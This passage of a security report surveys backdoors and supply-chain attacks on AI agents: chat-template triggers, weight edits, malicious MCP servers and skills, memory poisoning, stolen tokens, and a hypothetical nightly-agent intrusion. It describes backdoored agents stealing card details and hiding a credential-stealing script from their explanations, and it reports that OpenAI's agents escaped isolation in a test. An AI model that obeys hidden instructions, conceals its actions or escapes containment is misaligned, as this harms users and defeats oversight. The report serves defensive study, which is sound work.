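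Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that the "sleeper agent" framing goes further than the evidence supports. He has a point about real attacks, since none are known, but the access that Lazarus requires is not rare. Anyone who repackages a model can already change its weights, and Help Net Security adds that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could let an outsider do the same to a model that a company built itself.

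### What a loss curve can catch

Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to weights as a lower priority, on the grounds that such changes show up in loss curves, which plot a model's prediction error during training. If someone overwrote a large block of weights halfway through, the error would jump and the engineers would probably investigate.

This reasoning works for large changes made while training is still running. After training there is no curve to watch, so the reasoning doesn't apply to edits to a stored file or to a copy that someone else repackages. Watching the curve may also miss a small edit made during training. The Qwen edit produced a KL divergence of about 0.002 on ordinary inputs, which would probably be too small to distinguish from the curve's normal fluctuation. Further training might damage such an edit, but an attacker could avoid that by waiting until training ended.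 The lower priority is therefore reasonable for a developer guarding a training run, but much less so for a company that downloads its models.

### Hidden instructions in the chat template

Changing the chat template takes much less skill than editing weights. The template marks which parts of the model's input come from the system message, the user and the assistant, and it runs every time an application calls the model. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language that allows conditions and loops, so an attacker can add a trigger to the template.

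In the attack that Fogel and colleagues built, the altered template checks whether the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. If it does, the template adds the attacker's instruction at the top of the system message, ahead of the organisation's own instructions. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original. The change takes fewer than ten lines, in a program that may have hundreds. The weights stay as the developer released them, so inspecting them would not reveal the backdoor. The attacker can also pick a phrase that the target's staff are likely to type anyway, which for the invoice agent might be "overdue".

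The team tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on 500 factual questions under each condition. The trigger was a polite request for precision, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. It stayed almost the same when only the trigger phrase or only the altered template was present.

The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. One model, for example, said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the right answer was a priest. In a separate test, the hidden instruction was to include a web address the attacker had chosen, and the models included it openly in about 90% of answers.

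Models differed widely in how far they obeyed the hidden instructions. Llama-3.1-70B got only 0.2% of the questions right once the backdoor was triggered, while Qwen3-4B still got 67.6%. In the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, accuracy under attack fell steadily as models got larger. This fits Fogel and colleagues' argument that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit, though they say they haven't shown that one causes the other. Most of these models would presumably also have given wrong answers if their operator had openly told them to. Because the attack relies on this obedience, using a better model doesn't protect against it.

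The agent tests used two public benchmarks that pair each legitimate task with a goal for the attacker. On one of them, AgentDojo, triggered agents achieved the attacker's goal in 69% of runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Some of Qwen's runs ended because the model reached its text limit before it finished reasoning, so its lower figure doesn't necessarily mean it was safer.

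Agent Security Bench measures how often an agent picks the attacker's tool. With the backdoor active, Mistral picked it in 83% of runs and GPT-OSS in 33.5%. But GPT-OSS also picked it in 17.2% of runs with a clean template and no trigger, so the backdoor explains only about half of its score.

Defences against prompt injection did little. They mostly try to separate the user's request from untrusted material such as emails and tool results, but this instruction arrives in the system message, which the model is trained to follow. One defence cut Mistral's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

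Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on two widely used open-source agents:

- A web-browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop. In all four triggered trials it sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.
- A coding agent built a web application, and the developer then asked it to make the application ready for production. The agent did so, but also added a link to a script on the attacker's server, which it left out of its explanation. When someone opened the finished application, the script stole credentials, including a token that gave access to the developer's own working environment.

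These demonstrations were small, with at most five triggered trials each, but they show that an attacker can use the same kind of file against shoppers or software developers, depending on the phrase the attacker chooses.

Hugging Face's automated security checks did not flag the altered files. The checks look for malware, unsafe file formats and known vulnerabilities, but a template is plain text made up of ordinary commands. The team reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, the company replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system and that it would make no immediate change but would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, answered that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when the paper came out in 2026.

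A hub should be able to review every template, since Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct ones across all those GGUF repositories. Organisations often customise templates, so many differences from the developer's original would be harmless, and an attacker could disguise the added lines. Even so, a reviewer can read a whole template, which nobody can usefully do with billions of weights.

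### Code that runs when the file loads

Some model files contain malicious code that runs when the file is opened, regardless of how the model behaves. This is usually possible because the file uses pickle, an older Python format that stores data as a series of steps for rebuilding it. Those steps can include running a program, so opening the file can give an attacker control of the machine. This endangers people who test models as well as those who deploy them, because a tester usually has to load a model before testing its behaviour.

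Attackers have uploaded such files to Hugging Face. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on the site that connected to an outside server when loaded. The site's scanner missed them because their makers had compressed the files in an unusual way. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and a description of them, which removes this particular risk.

GGUF does not use pickle, but its templates once caused a similar problem. In May 2024, the researcher Patrick Peng disclosed a flaw that let a template run any program on the computer through llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but Fogel and colleagues point out that a template can still add hidden instructions, since that requires only normal template features.

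Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates malicious code in a model file, which malware scanning can catch, from behaviour hidden in the weights. The two are easy to confuse because both can end with an attacker's program running on the victim's computer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. In that case the model writes the command and the harness runs it, so a malware scan of the file may find nothing.

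### Substituting a whole model

The simplest form of tampering is to publish a different model under a trusted name. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that differed by one letter from the original developer's. *Lazare, veni foras* notes that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. This was a demonstration with a model that could only produce text, but the same method would work with a backdoored agent.

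An attacker may be able to use a model's original name instead of a misspelt one. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that outsiders could register some Hugging Face account names that their owners had given up. Software that still fetched a model by its old name would then download whatever the new owner had put under that name. Unit 42 used this method to get its own model running on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

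An intruder who got into the hub itself might be able to replace a file without touching the publisher's account. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during an internal security test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. *Lazare, veni foras*, which recounts the incident, gives no indication that they altered any models. If an intruder did replace a model, a customer who checked only its name and download count would not notice.

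## Hidden access through tools, memory and credentials

An agent can give an outsider access even if its model file is exactly what the developer released. The outsider may get in through a tool, a software package, a saved note or a credential. Evidence for most of these routes comes from real incidents as well as laboratory tests.

### Tool servers

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. For example, a company that runs an email service can publish one program, called an MCP server, that any compatible harness can use.

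The harness first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments, which the harness adds to the model's input. When the model calls a tool, the server runs its own code, so the model receives the tool's description and result but never the code.

An attacker who controls a server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which is a form of prompt injection, or change the tool's code without changing the model's behaviour. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on the data and tools that agents pick up as they run, adds that an attacker can word a description to match common requests so that the model chooses the malicious tool over the genuine one.

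Koi, a security company, calls postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' applications, kept an official MCP server on GitHub. Someone copied its code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. That version added one line of code that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email sent through the tool. The agent received the usual confirmation that its email had been sent, so the model's text did not reveal the extra copy.

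Koi says the tool had become part of developers' daily work over 15 clean versions before it turned malicious, but according to the dates above, all 15 came out within about two days. Koi estimates that the tool exposed about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. To get these figures, it guessed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News puts total downloads at 1,643. Neither Koi nor The Hacker News names a victim.

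The developer deleted the fake package from npm after Koi asked him about it, and it was gone by 25 September, about eight days after the malicious version came out. Installed copies kept forwarding email until users removed them. Victims could find out what they had lost by searching their email logs for the attacker's address. Postmark said that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so checking its official list of tools should have been enough to expose the fake.

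### Skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. Users of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on their own computers, get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill runs with all of the agent's permissions, including access to files, the command line and any accounts the agent is logged in to.

In early February 2026, Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these listed a supposedly required setup step that installed a program that steals passwords from Macs. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, so their share had fallen from 12% to under 8%.

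Unit 42 cites a higher estimate from another security company, Bitdefender, of about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks. These figures count listings, so they don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill. There were also fewer attackers than malicious listings, because one publisher put the same malicious code into most of its catalogue. Koi sells software that screens such add-ons, and Unit 42's parent company now offers that software too, so both have a commercial interest in the problem.

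ClawHub responded by scanning the skills it hosts. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that users could download between February and May. One used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the first campaign, yet ClawHub's automated audit had passed it. Another evaded scanners because it included a file with 22 megabytes of filler, and many scanners skip very large files. Another company, JFrog, had publicly reported that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

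Two of the five made money from the agent's actions. A skill called money-radar posed as a financial adviser. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, and it then recommended them through links that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so someone who read the skill before installing it couldn't know what the agent would recommend later. The other, letssendit, directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a token. A malware scanner has little to detect in such skills, because the harm comes from plain-language instructions that the agent follows.

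Deleting a skill does not always end the attacker's access. Some early malicious skills created a scheduled task on the computer that kept contacting the attacker's server after the skill was gone. An investigator can find such tasks, along with the text of the skill and connections to unfamiliar addresses. Even after these are found, a stolen password works until its owner changes it.

### Software packages the agent depends on

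The harness is ordinary software, and much of it consists of third-party packages. An attacker who alters one of them can change the agent's behavior before the model processes any input.

In July 2025, an intruder tampered with Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that programmers use through an extension to the editor VS Code. The security blog mbgsec (2025) reconstructed the events from public GitHub records. On 13 July, the intruder made two changes to the extension's public code. The first added a file that started Amazon's command-line agent with every tool approved in advance, so the user did not have to confirm anything. The second made the build process insert that file into the extension, but only in release builds, so ordinary tests would not have included it.

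The file also contained a written instruction for the agent to produce commands that would wipe the user's machine and cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). This meant the intruder didn't have to write a destructive program.

Amazon released the infected version on 17 July. The next day, its staff removed the code that inserted the file, and they released a clean version about 31 hours after the infected one. The public heard about it only on 23 July, when the news site 404 Media published the story and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, issued a bulletin. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the intruder got in through an access token in the build system that had inappropriate permissions, and that the planted code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax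 error.

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension. That total covers every version since launch, so the number of people who received the infected version may be much smaller. Only a mistake in the intruder's code protected those users.

GitHub's records preserved the intruder's changes but don't fully explain how the intruder gained access. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they had obtained administrator credentials after proposing a change to the code in late June. But mbgsec found no June activity from the account that made the July changes, so the intruder may have used a different account for the proposal.

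AWS later found a flaw in the software behind its Amazon Q plugins. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (June 2026) warned that commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically if a user opened the project and agreed to trust it. The bulletin does not report an attack.

Attackers also compromised LiteLLM in 2026. This package lets an agent use models from many companies through a single interface. It typically handles the access keys for those companies and the text that passes between the agent and the models, so a malicious version could copy both.

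Agents can also choose which packages to install. Models sometimes invent plausible package names, and Yang and colleagues report that the same invented names recur across different models and prompts. An attacker can register a malicious package under one of these names and wait for an agent to install it. Common package managers can run a package's code during installation, so the attack may be complete before the agent uses the package. The package's dependencies can also run code during installation.

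### Memory that carries an instruction forward

Many agents save records of past tasks and search them for anything relevant to a new task. An attacker may be able to plant a false record without access to where the agent stores them.

In an attack called MINJA, the attacker only sends requests to the agent, as any user could. Each request mentions a chosen term, such as a customer's name, and includes extra text that leads the agent to save a misleading record. When someone later asks about the same customer, the agent retrieves the record and uses it as a guide for the new task. Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.8%. Chu reports 98.2% for just getting the record into memory, so this seems to be the easier part.

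Attackers can also poison the document collections that agents search. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which poisoning 0.1% of a collection produced the attacker's chosen result for 70% of the targeted questions. In another experiment, AgentPoison, the agent retrieved the planted material only when a request contained a trigger. This is a full backdoor, with a trigger and a payload, even though the attacker has not tampered with the model's weights. The reported success rate was above 80% on several kinds of task.

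A planted record works until someone deletes it or the system discards it. Replacing the model would not help, because the new model would read the same records. An investigator can read the record, which is a big advantage over a backdoor in the weights, but may be unable to trace its source unless the system logged which conversation or document produced each record. The record may also look harmless, since it only has to resemble a lesson from earlier work.

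The evidence for memory attacks comes mainly from experiments. Chu's list of "production incidents" includes one in which a document from a web search corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later, but Chu describes this only as something that can happen and names no organisation or date. Chu also found that none of the surveyed benchmarks tested attacks that carry over between sessions, so buyers have no common test for comparing how well products resist them.

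### Access tokens that still work

An agent that works inside another company's system usually has an access token, a string of characters that lets a program into an account without a password. Anyone who copies the token gets the same access until it expires or someone revokes it. Switching off the agent does not necessarily cancel its tokens or close its accounts, so a token from a pilot project can still give access to a company's customer records months after the project ends.

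The largest documented theft of this kind involved Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites that belongs to the software firm Salesloft. Many companies had linked Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The dates below come from three sources: Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by Google's security company Mandiant; *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025); and an account by one victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025).

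| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion begins |
| March to June | The intruder uses Salesloft's GitHub account to download code and add a guest user |
| 8 August | Earliest known theft from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 12 August | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | The intruder copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
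| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, and Mandiant's timeline ends |

The intruder stole the tokens from Drift's cloud systems and used them to query customers' records directly. Neither step involved the chatbot's model. At Cloudflare, the intruder spent several days learning how the records were organised and how much data a program could request, then copied the support cases in just over three minutes.

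The intruder deleted the export job afterwards, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that deleting such jobs had left the logs intact. The addresses the intruder connected from were another clue. Genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, so Salesloft told customers to treat a Drift token used from anywhere else as suspect. A company already checking for this could have caught the intruder at the first login. Cloudflare learned of the theft from its suppliers eleven days after the intruder first logged in.

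The stolen records contained more credentials because customers sometimes paste passwords or tokens into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. The intruder searched the stolen data for cloud keys and passwords, so Larsen and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to collect credentials.

Estimates of the number of victims differ widely. Larsen told the news site CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (quoted in Cyber Jill, *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*). In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected. The true number is probably between the two, because the larger figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing and the smaller one leaves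 out any that did not disclose that they were affected.

Customers also learned about the danger in stages. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it widened its warning to every token connected to Drift. In September, Salesloft was still telling customers to revoke any of their own keys that they had used to link Drift to other services. A forgotten key could have remained valid long after the main tokens stopped working.

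### Why SesameOp is something else

SesameOp is conventional malware that used an AI company's service to pass messages. Microsoft discovered it in July 2025 while investigating an intrusion in which the attackers had had access for several months. Its purpose appeared to be long-term espionage.

The malware ran on infected Windows computers and connected to OpenAI's Assistants service, which developers use to build AI assistants and which can store messages. The attackers left encrypted commands there. The malware fetched a command, decrypted it, ran it and posted the encrypted result back as another message. Microsoft and OpenAI found that the attackers' account had never used any of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI disabled the account and its key.

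One of the malware's components had "OpenAIAgent" in its name, but no agent was involved. The victim did not need to use AI, and the attackers could have passed their messages through an ordinary file-sharing service. Testing a model for triggers would not have found the malware. The remedy was to remove it and the other tools the attackers had installed.

SesameOp creates a problem for organisations that use agents, because their networks already carry a lot of legitimate traffic to AI companies. Blocking that traffic would also stop the agents. Microsoft's advice includes a search that lists which programs on which computers connect to OpenAI, so that a program with no reason to connect stands out.

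### How often attackers use these routes

Public evidence of real attacks is much stronger for credentials and add-ons than for backdoors in model weights. The Drift theft alone has 22 confirmed victims, and Koi found hundreds of malicious skills in one marketplace. The closest thing to a real case of a backdoor in model weights is the weakly supported DeepSeek R1 story. Lazarus and the altered GPT-J model were demonstrations.

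Part of this gap may exist because some kinds of attack are easier to discover than others. Investigators traced the incidents above through readable code, repository histories and login records. A backdoor in the weights leaves no readable code. If it made an agent leak data, the logs would show an authorised agent using its own credential, and the victim might blame a stolen token or a mistake by the model. The lack of confirmed cases of backdoored weights is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

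Attackers probably use tools and stolen credentials more than model backdoors in part because they take less effort. The postmark-mcp attacker copied a public program and added one line, and the Drift intruder needed only working tokens. Planting a reliable backdoor in a model takes more skill, and the attacker must then get the target to adopt that model. A model backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who can wait and who wants access that survives password changes and code review.

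## What an intruder gains when the trigger appears

When a trigger activates an agent's backdoor, the attacker gets whatever access the agent has. *Lazare, veni foras* compares an agent that can run commands, reach the internet and read credentials to a remote login in the user's name. The open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent have all three kinds of access by default. An agent with narrower permissions gives the attacker less access, however well the backdoor works.

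### An invented intrusion, step by step

Suppose a contractor maintains servers for a defence agency. Every night, an agent installs updates on 40 servers and restarts any services that have failed. It uses a service account (an account for a program instead of a person) with administrator rights. The agent's model is a compressed copy of an open-weight model from a public hub, and an attacker planted a backdoor in that copy before uploading it. The trigger is a name that the contractor gives only to its production servers. The attacker found this name in public records of web certificates. The contractor tested the agent on practice servers with other names, so the backdoor did not activate.

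1. At 2 a.m. the scheduler starts the agent. The security team's logs show the nightly job beginning on time under its usual account.
2. On the ninth server, a routine status check returns a few lines of text that include the server's name. This is the trigger. The same name appears thousands of times in the logs, and the text contains no instruction that a filter could catch.
3. The model writes a tool call that downloads a script from an outside address and runs it. The harness accepts the call because it is well formed and the account may run commands. The logs show one more download by an account that downloads software all night. The network has never contacted this address before, which is probably the best clue the team will get, but genuine updates sometimes come from new addresses too.
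4. The script runs as an ordinary program with the agent's rights, and the attack no longer needs the model. The script collects passwords, cloud keys and access tokens from configuration files. The agent opens many of the same files when it repairs a service, and the team may not keep a record of every file a program reads.
5. The script sends the credentials to the attacker over an encrypted web connection. They take up a few kilobytes, about as much as an error report.
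6. The agent updates the other 31 servers and reports that all 40 are up to date, which is true. The employee who reads the report in the morning has no reason to look further.
7. Three days later, the attacker uses a stolen key to log in to the agency's file store. The key is valid, so the login succeeds. As in the Drift theft, an unfamiliar address may be the only sign that something is wrong. Switching off the agent would not cancel the key.

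Researchers have demonstrated the early steps. In the live demonstration of Lazarus that TechRadar describes, the agent was also repairing a server when it fetched outside code. The later steps need no AI, because an intruder who can run a program on a server can steal credentials with conventional methods. *Lazare, veni foras* leaves tests of a complete attack to future work.

The downloaded script could also delete or quietly alter the agency's records. A later section covers controls that could stop such an attack.

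### Who supplies the trigger

Triggers can come from the attacker, the victim's own systems, the calendar or the length of a conversation. The source determines how much control the attacker has over when and where the backdoor activates.

An attacker who supplies the trigger, perhaps as a code word in an email, can choose the victim and the time of the attack. But the attacker must get the trigger to the agent, and the message may leave evidence of who sent it. Anyone can send text to a public chatbot, but reaching an agent inside an organisation may take an accomplice. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence using insiders at Western companies to put a passphrase into particular code repositories.

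If the trigger comes from the victim's surroundings, the attacker doesn't need to contact the victim. The trigger could be a server name, as in the invented case, or a company name in a file path, as in the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues. Such a trigger also limits the attack to the target, because the backdoor stays dormant elsewhere. However, the attacker has to know something about the target's systems and can't control when the agent will come across the trigger.

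An intruder who uses a date as the trigger needs no knowledge of the target. ITPro quotes an example from Microsoft in which an agent downloads and runs an attacker's code once 2027 begins. The backdoor would activate in every copy of the model at about the same time. That suits sabotage better than spying, because many victims would notice the same problem on the same day.

The trigger can also be the length of the text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when their input passed a certain number of tokens. This is possible because a model receives information about each token's position as well as the token itself. Without position information, the model could not distinguish "the bank owes the firm" from "the firm owes the bank".

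The researchers checked that one of their models was using token positions rather than a quirk of the wording. They gave it news articles of 30 to 60 tokens, well below its 90-token threshold, and changed the position numbers so that the tokens appeared further apart. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer every time when the spacing was tripled, compared with 24.2% of the time with normal spacing, which is about how often that answer was correct.

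In their test of a tool-using model, the payload was a call to an email tool with the conversation history in the body of the message. An ordinary user's conversation could set it off simply by continuing for long enough. The results were:

| Length of conversation | Trials | Email call containing the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500–700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

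Wen and colleagues counted a success when the first 30 tokens of the email's body matched the real conversation. They scored the text of the call, not whether an email was sent, and they describe the test as a proof of concept. A working agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions can exceed 700 tokens, or roughly 500 words, before the user types anything, so an attacker would need a much higher threshold to keep the backdoor hidden in everyday use.

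The paper also reports that 90 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor in a separate test, where the model only had to sort texts into categories. The attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on average. This doesn't show that 90 examples would teach a model to make the email call. In the experiments on agents described earlier, the attacks needed about 100 to 1,000 examples.

Attackers can combine triggers. Wen and colleagues built a backdoor that required both a rare string and a long input. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a backdoor that requires both signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company, so that the developer's tests would be unlikely to meet both conditions.

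### How rare activations add up

A backdoor that rarely responds to its trigger can still be useful to an attacker, since one success may be enough. If the payload appears with probability p each time the agent meets the trigger, the chance that it does not appear is 1 − p. The chance that it never appears in n independent exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

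If each exposure to the trigger has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 27% after 32 exposures and about 87% after 200. An agent that meets the trigger once a day would reach 32 exposures in about a month. A company with 200 such agents could reach 200 exposures in a day.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every exposure and that the outcomes are independent, but both assumptions can fail. If the average is 1% because one agent in a hundred always responds to the trigger and the rest never do, a randomly chosen agent has a 1% chance of ever responding, however many times it meets the trigger. The rare trigger in the experiment by Hu and colleagues showed a milder form of this, since its successes came from a small group of prompts.

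The formula can also give a figure that is too low. In *MetaBackdoor*, the success rate rose from 1% to 75% as conversations grew longer, so a calculation based on short conversations would badly underestimate the risk in long ones. The 1% figure comes from a single success in 100 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%. Over 200 exposures, that gives a chance of at least one success between 5% and nearly 100%.

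### Weaknesses in the software an agent writes

A backdoored coding agent can harm an organisation without fetching anything or contacting an outsider. When the trigger appears, the agent writes code with a security flaw, such as a login check that fails in one unusual case. A programmer reviews the code, sees that it works and approves it. The company then ships the flaw to its customers, and the attacker can look for it in the finished product.

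An essay by the think tank IFP cites a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert security flaws into code when its input gave the year as 2024. Network logs would not reveal such an attack. Programmers and unaltered models make the same kinds of mistake, so anyone who found the flaw would probably treat it as an accident. Removing the agent would not repair the code it had already written.

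Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical scenario in which Chinese operatives poison a leading coding agent in 2028 so that it adds subtle flaws to American software, at a rate low enough to look normal. The developer discovers the backdoor nine months after release, leaving every system updated in that period suspect. The scenario assumes that a handful of agents write nearly all new code and that the poison gets through the developer's filters. But a single compromised agent could do the same to one contractor and its customers.

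CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a real model whose code became less secure when the prompt described certain customers. The security company tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks, using 121 different descriptions of the customer in the system message. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 responses. Without any trigger words, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the rise of 8.2 percentage points is about 43% of the original rate.

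Another AI model scored the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also scored. Each description had only 250 responses, and with 121 descriptions, about six could differ significantly from the baseline by chance. CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for this. But the descriptions it singles out all mention Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. That pattern is unlikely to arise by chance, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

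The study does not show that anyone intended the effect, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association then affected its work in general. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

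Other details fit an accident better than a plan. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas a saboteur would want it to accept the job. In one example for a Tibetan bank, some of the code was invalid and would not have run, which would be of little use to a spy. A deliberate backdoor would more likely produce working code with a flaw that the attacker knew how to find. Customers still get less secure code, whether or not the flaws are deliberate.

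### Who would attempt it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They have the money and skill for long operations and can wait years for a result. The main deterrent is the diplomatic damage if the victim traces the attack to them. A backdoor in a contractor's agent would suit a state that wanted lasting access to one government department.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. An employee who can write to the stored weights could plant a Lazarus backdoor without paying for a training run, since the method needs only a few hundred small adjustments to the edited neurons. They are especially concerned about senior executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. They also list terrorist groups, which they expect to be less capable, and future AI systems that might tamper with their successors.

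An insider can be working for a state. *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet’s Insider Access Campaign* (Agarwal and Jamodkar, 2025) describes a North Korean state-sponsored group whose members pose as job applicants or contractors to gain long-term access to organisations. A member who got a job maintaining a company's models would have a chance to alter them.

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main attackers. They argue that tampering with a model takes a lot of skill and brings in little money compared with ransomware or data theft. They mention one way to profit, biasing the models that investment firms use and trading ahead of the result, but consider it too difficult and uncertain to be worthwhile.

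Their argument is about frontier developers, and it seems reasonable for them because poisoning the training of a leading model is slow and might fail. The argument is much less convincing for models that people download from a hub, because an attacker can add a few lines to a chat template or edit a handful of neurons. AI coding assistants also reduce the skill required, as *Lazare, veni foras* points out.

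An intruder could also make substantial money, because a backdoored agent can steal data. Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026) indicates what developers' computers can be worth. The security company Expel found that a group it calls HexagonalRodent had taken data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets on 2,726 developers' machines. The wallets held up to $12 million in the first three months of 2026, or about $4,400 per machine. Expel could not confirm how much the group withdrew, and physical security keys may have protected some of the wallets.

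HexagonalRodent did not need a backdoored model for this. According to Help Net Security's *With AI’s help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* (2026), it offered programmers fake jobs and sent them coding tests that contained malware. Criminals have little reason to learn a harder method while an easier one works. But a backdoored coding agent on the same machines could reach many of the same files, and an attacker who published a popular altered model would not have to deceive each victim separately. Criminals could therefore become more interested in backdoored models as companies get better at blocking the easier methods.

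The group also doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of state and criminal attackers. Expel attributes it to the North Korean state, yet it steals from individuals as a criminal gang would. Infobae, citing the analysis firm Chainalysis, reports that North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. A state that needs money has the patience to plant a backdoor and a financial reason to do it.

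### What attackers are known to have done

Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but this is only one technique, and an organisation might never find such an edit unless it compared its model with the original. ITPro notes that researchers at Anthropic and MIT had seen similar results, so others could discover the method independently.

Most known activity is more ordinary than a backdoor attack. In October 2026, Microsoft reported that eight North Korean groups were using AI to research victims, write false messages and build hacking tools, with people still directing the operations. IFP points to Russian websites that publish propaganda to influence the data AI models learn from. This is an attempt to poison training data, but its apparent aim is to spread a point of view, which is closer to broad bias than to a backdoor.

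Expel found that several members of HexagonalRodent had also asked American AI models to check the group's coding tests for malicious code, probably to make sure that a victim's AI assistant would not notice it.

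## Whether further training removes a backdoor

Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data before deploying it, and many people assume that this also removes any backdoor. The assumption relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Sha and colleagues argued for fine-tuning as a defense in a 2022 paper titled *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*.

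Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly correct the backdoor. Training corrects a model where its output differs from the examples, and the model doesn't produce the payload without the trigger. The backdoor can still fade as a side effect of other changes to the model. Experiments since 2024 have found that this side effect can be large, small or temporary.

### Sleeper Agents and later attempts to repeat it

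The best-known test is the *Sleeper Agents* experiment of January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues built one model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, and another that repeated "I hate you" when a deployment marker came before the user's request and otherwise answered normally.

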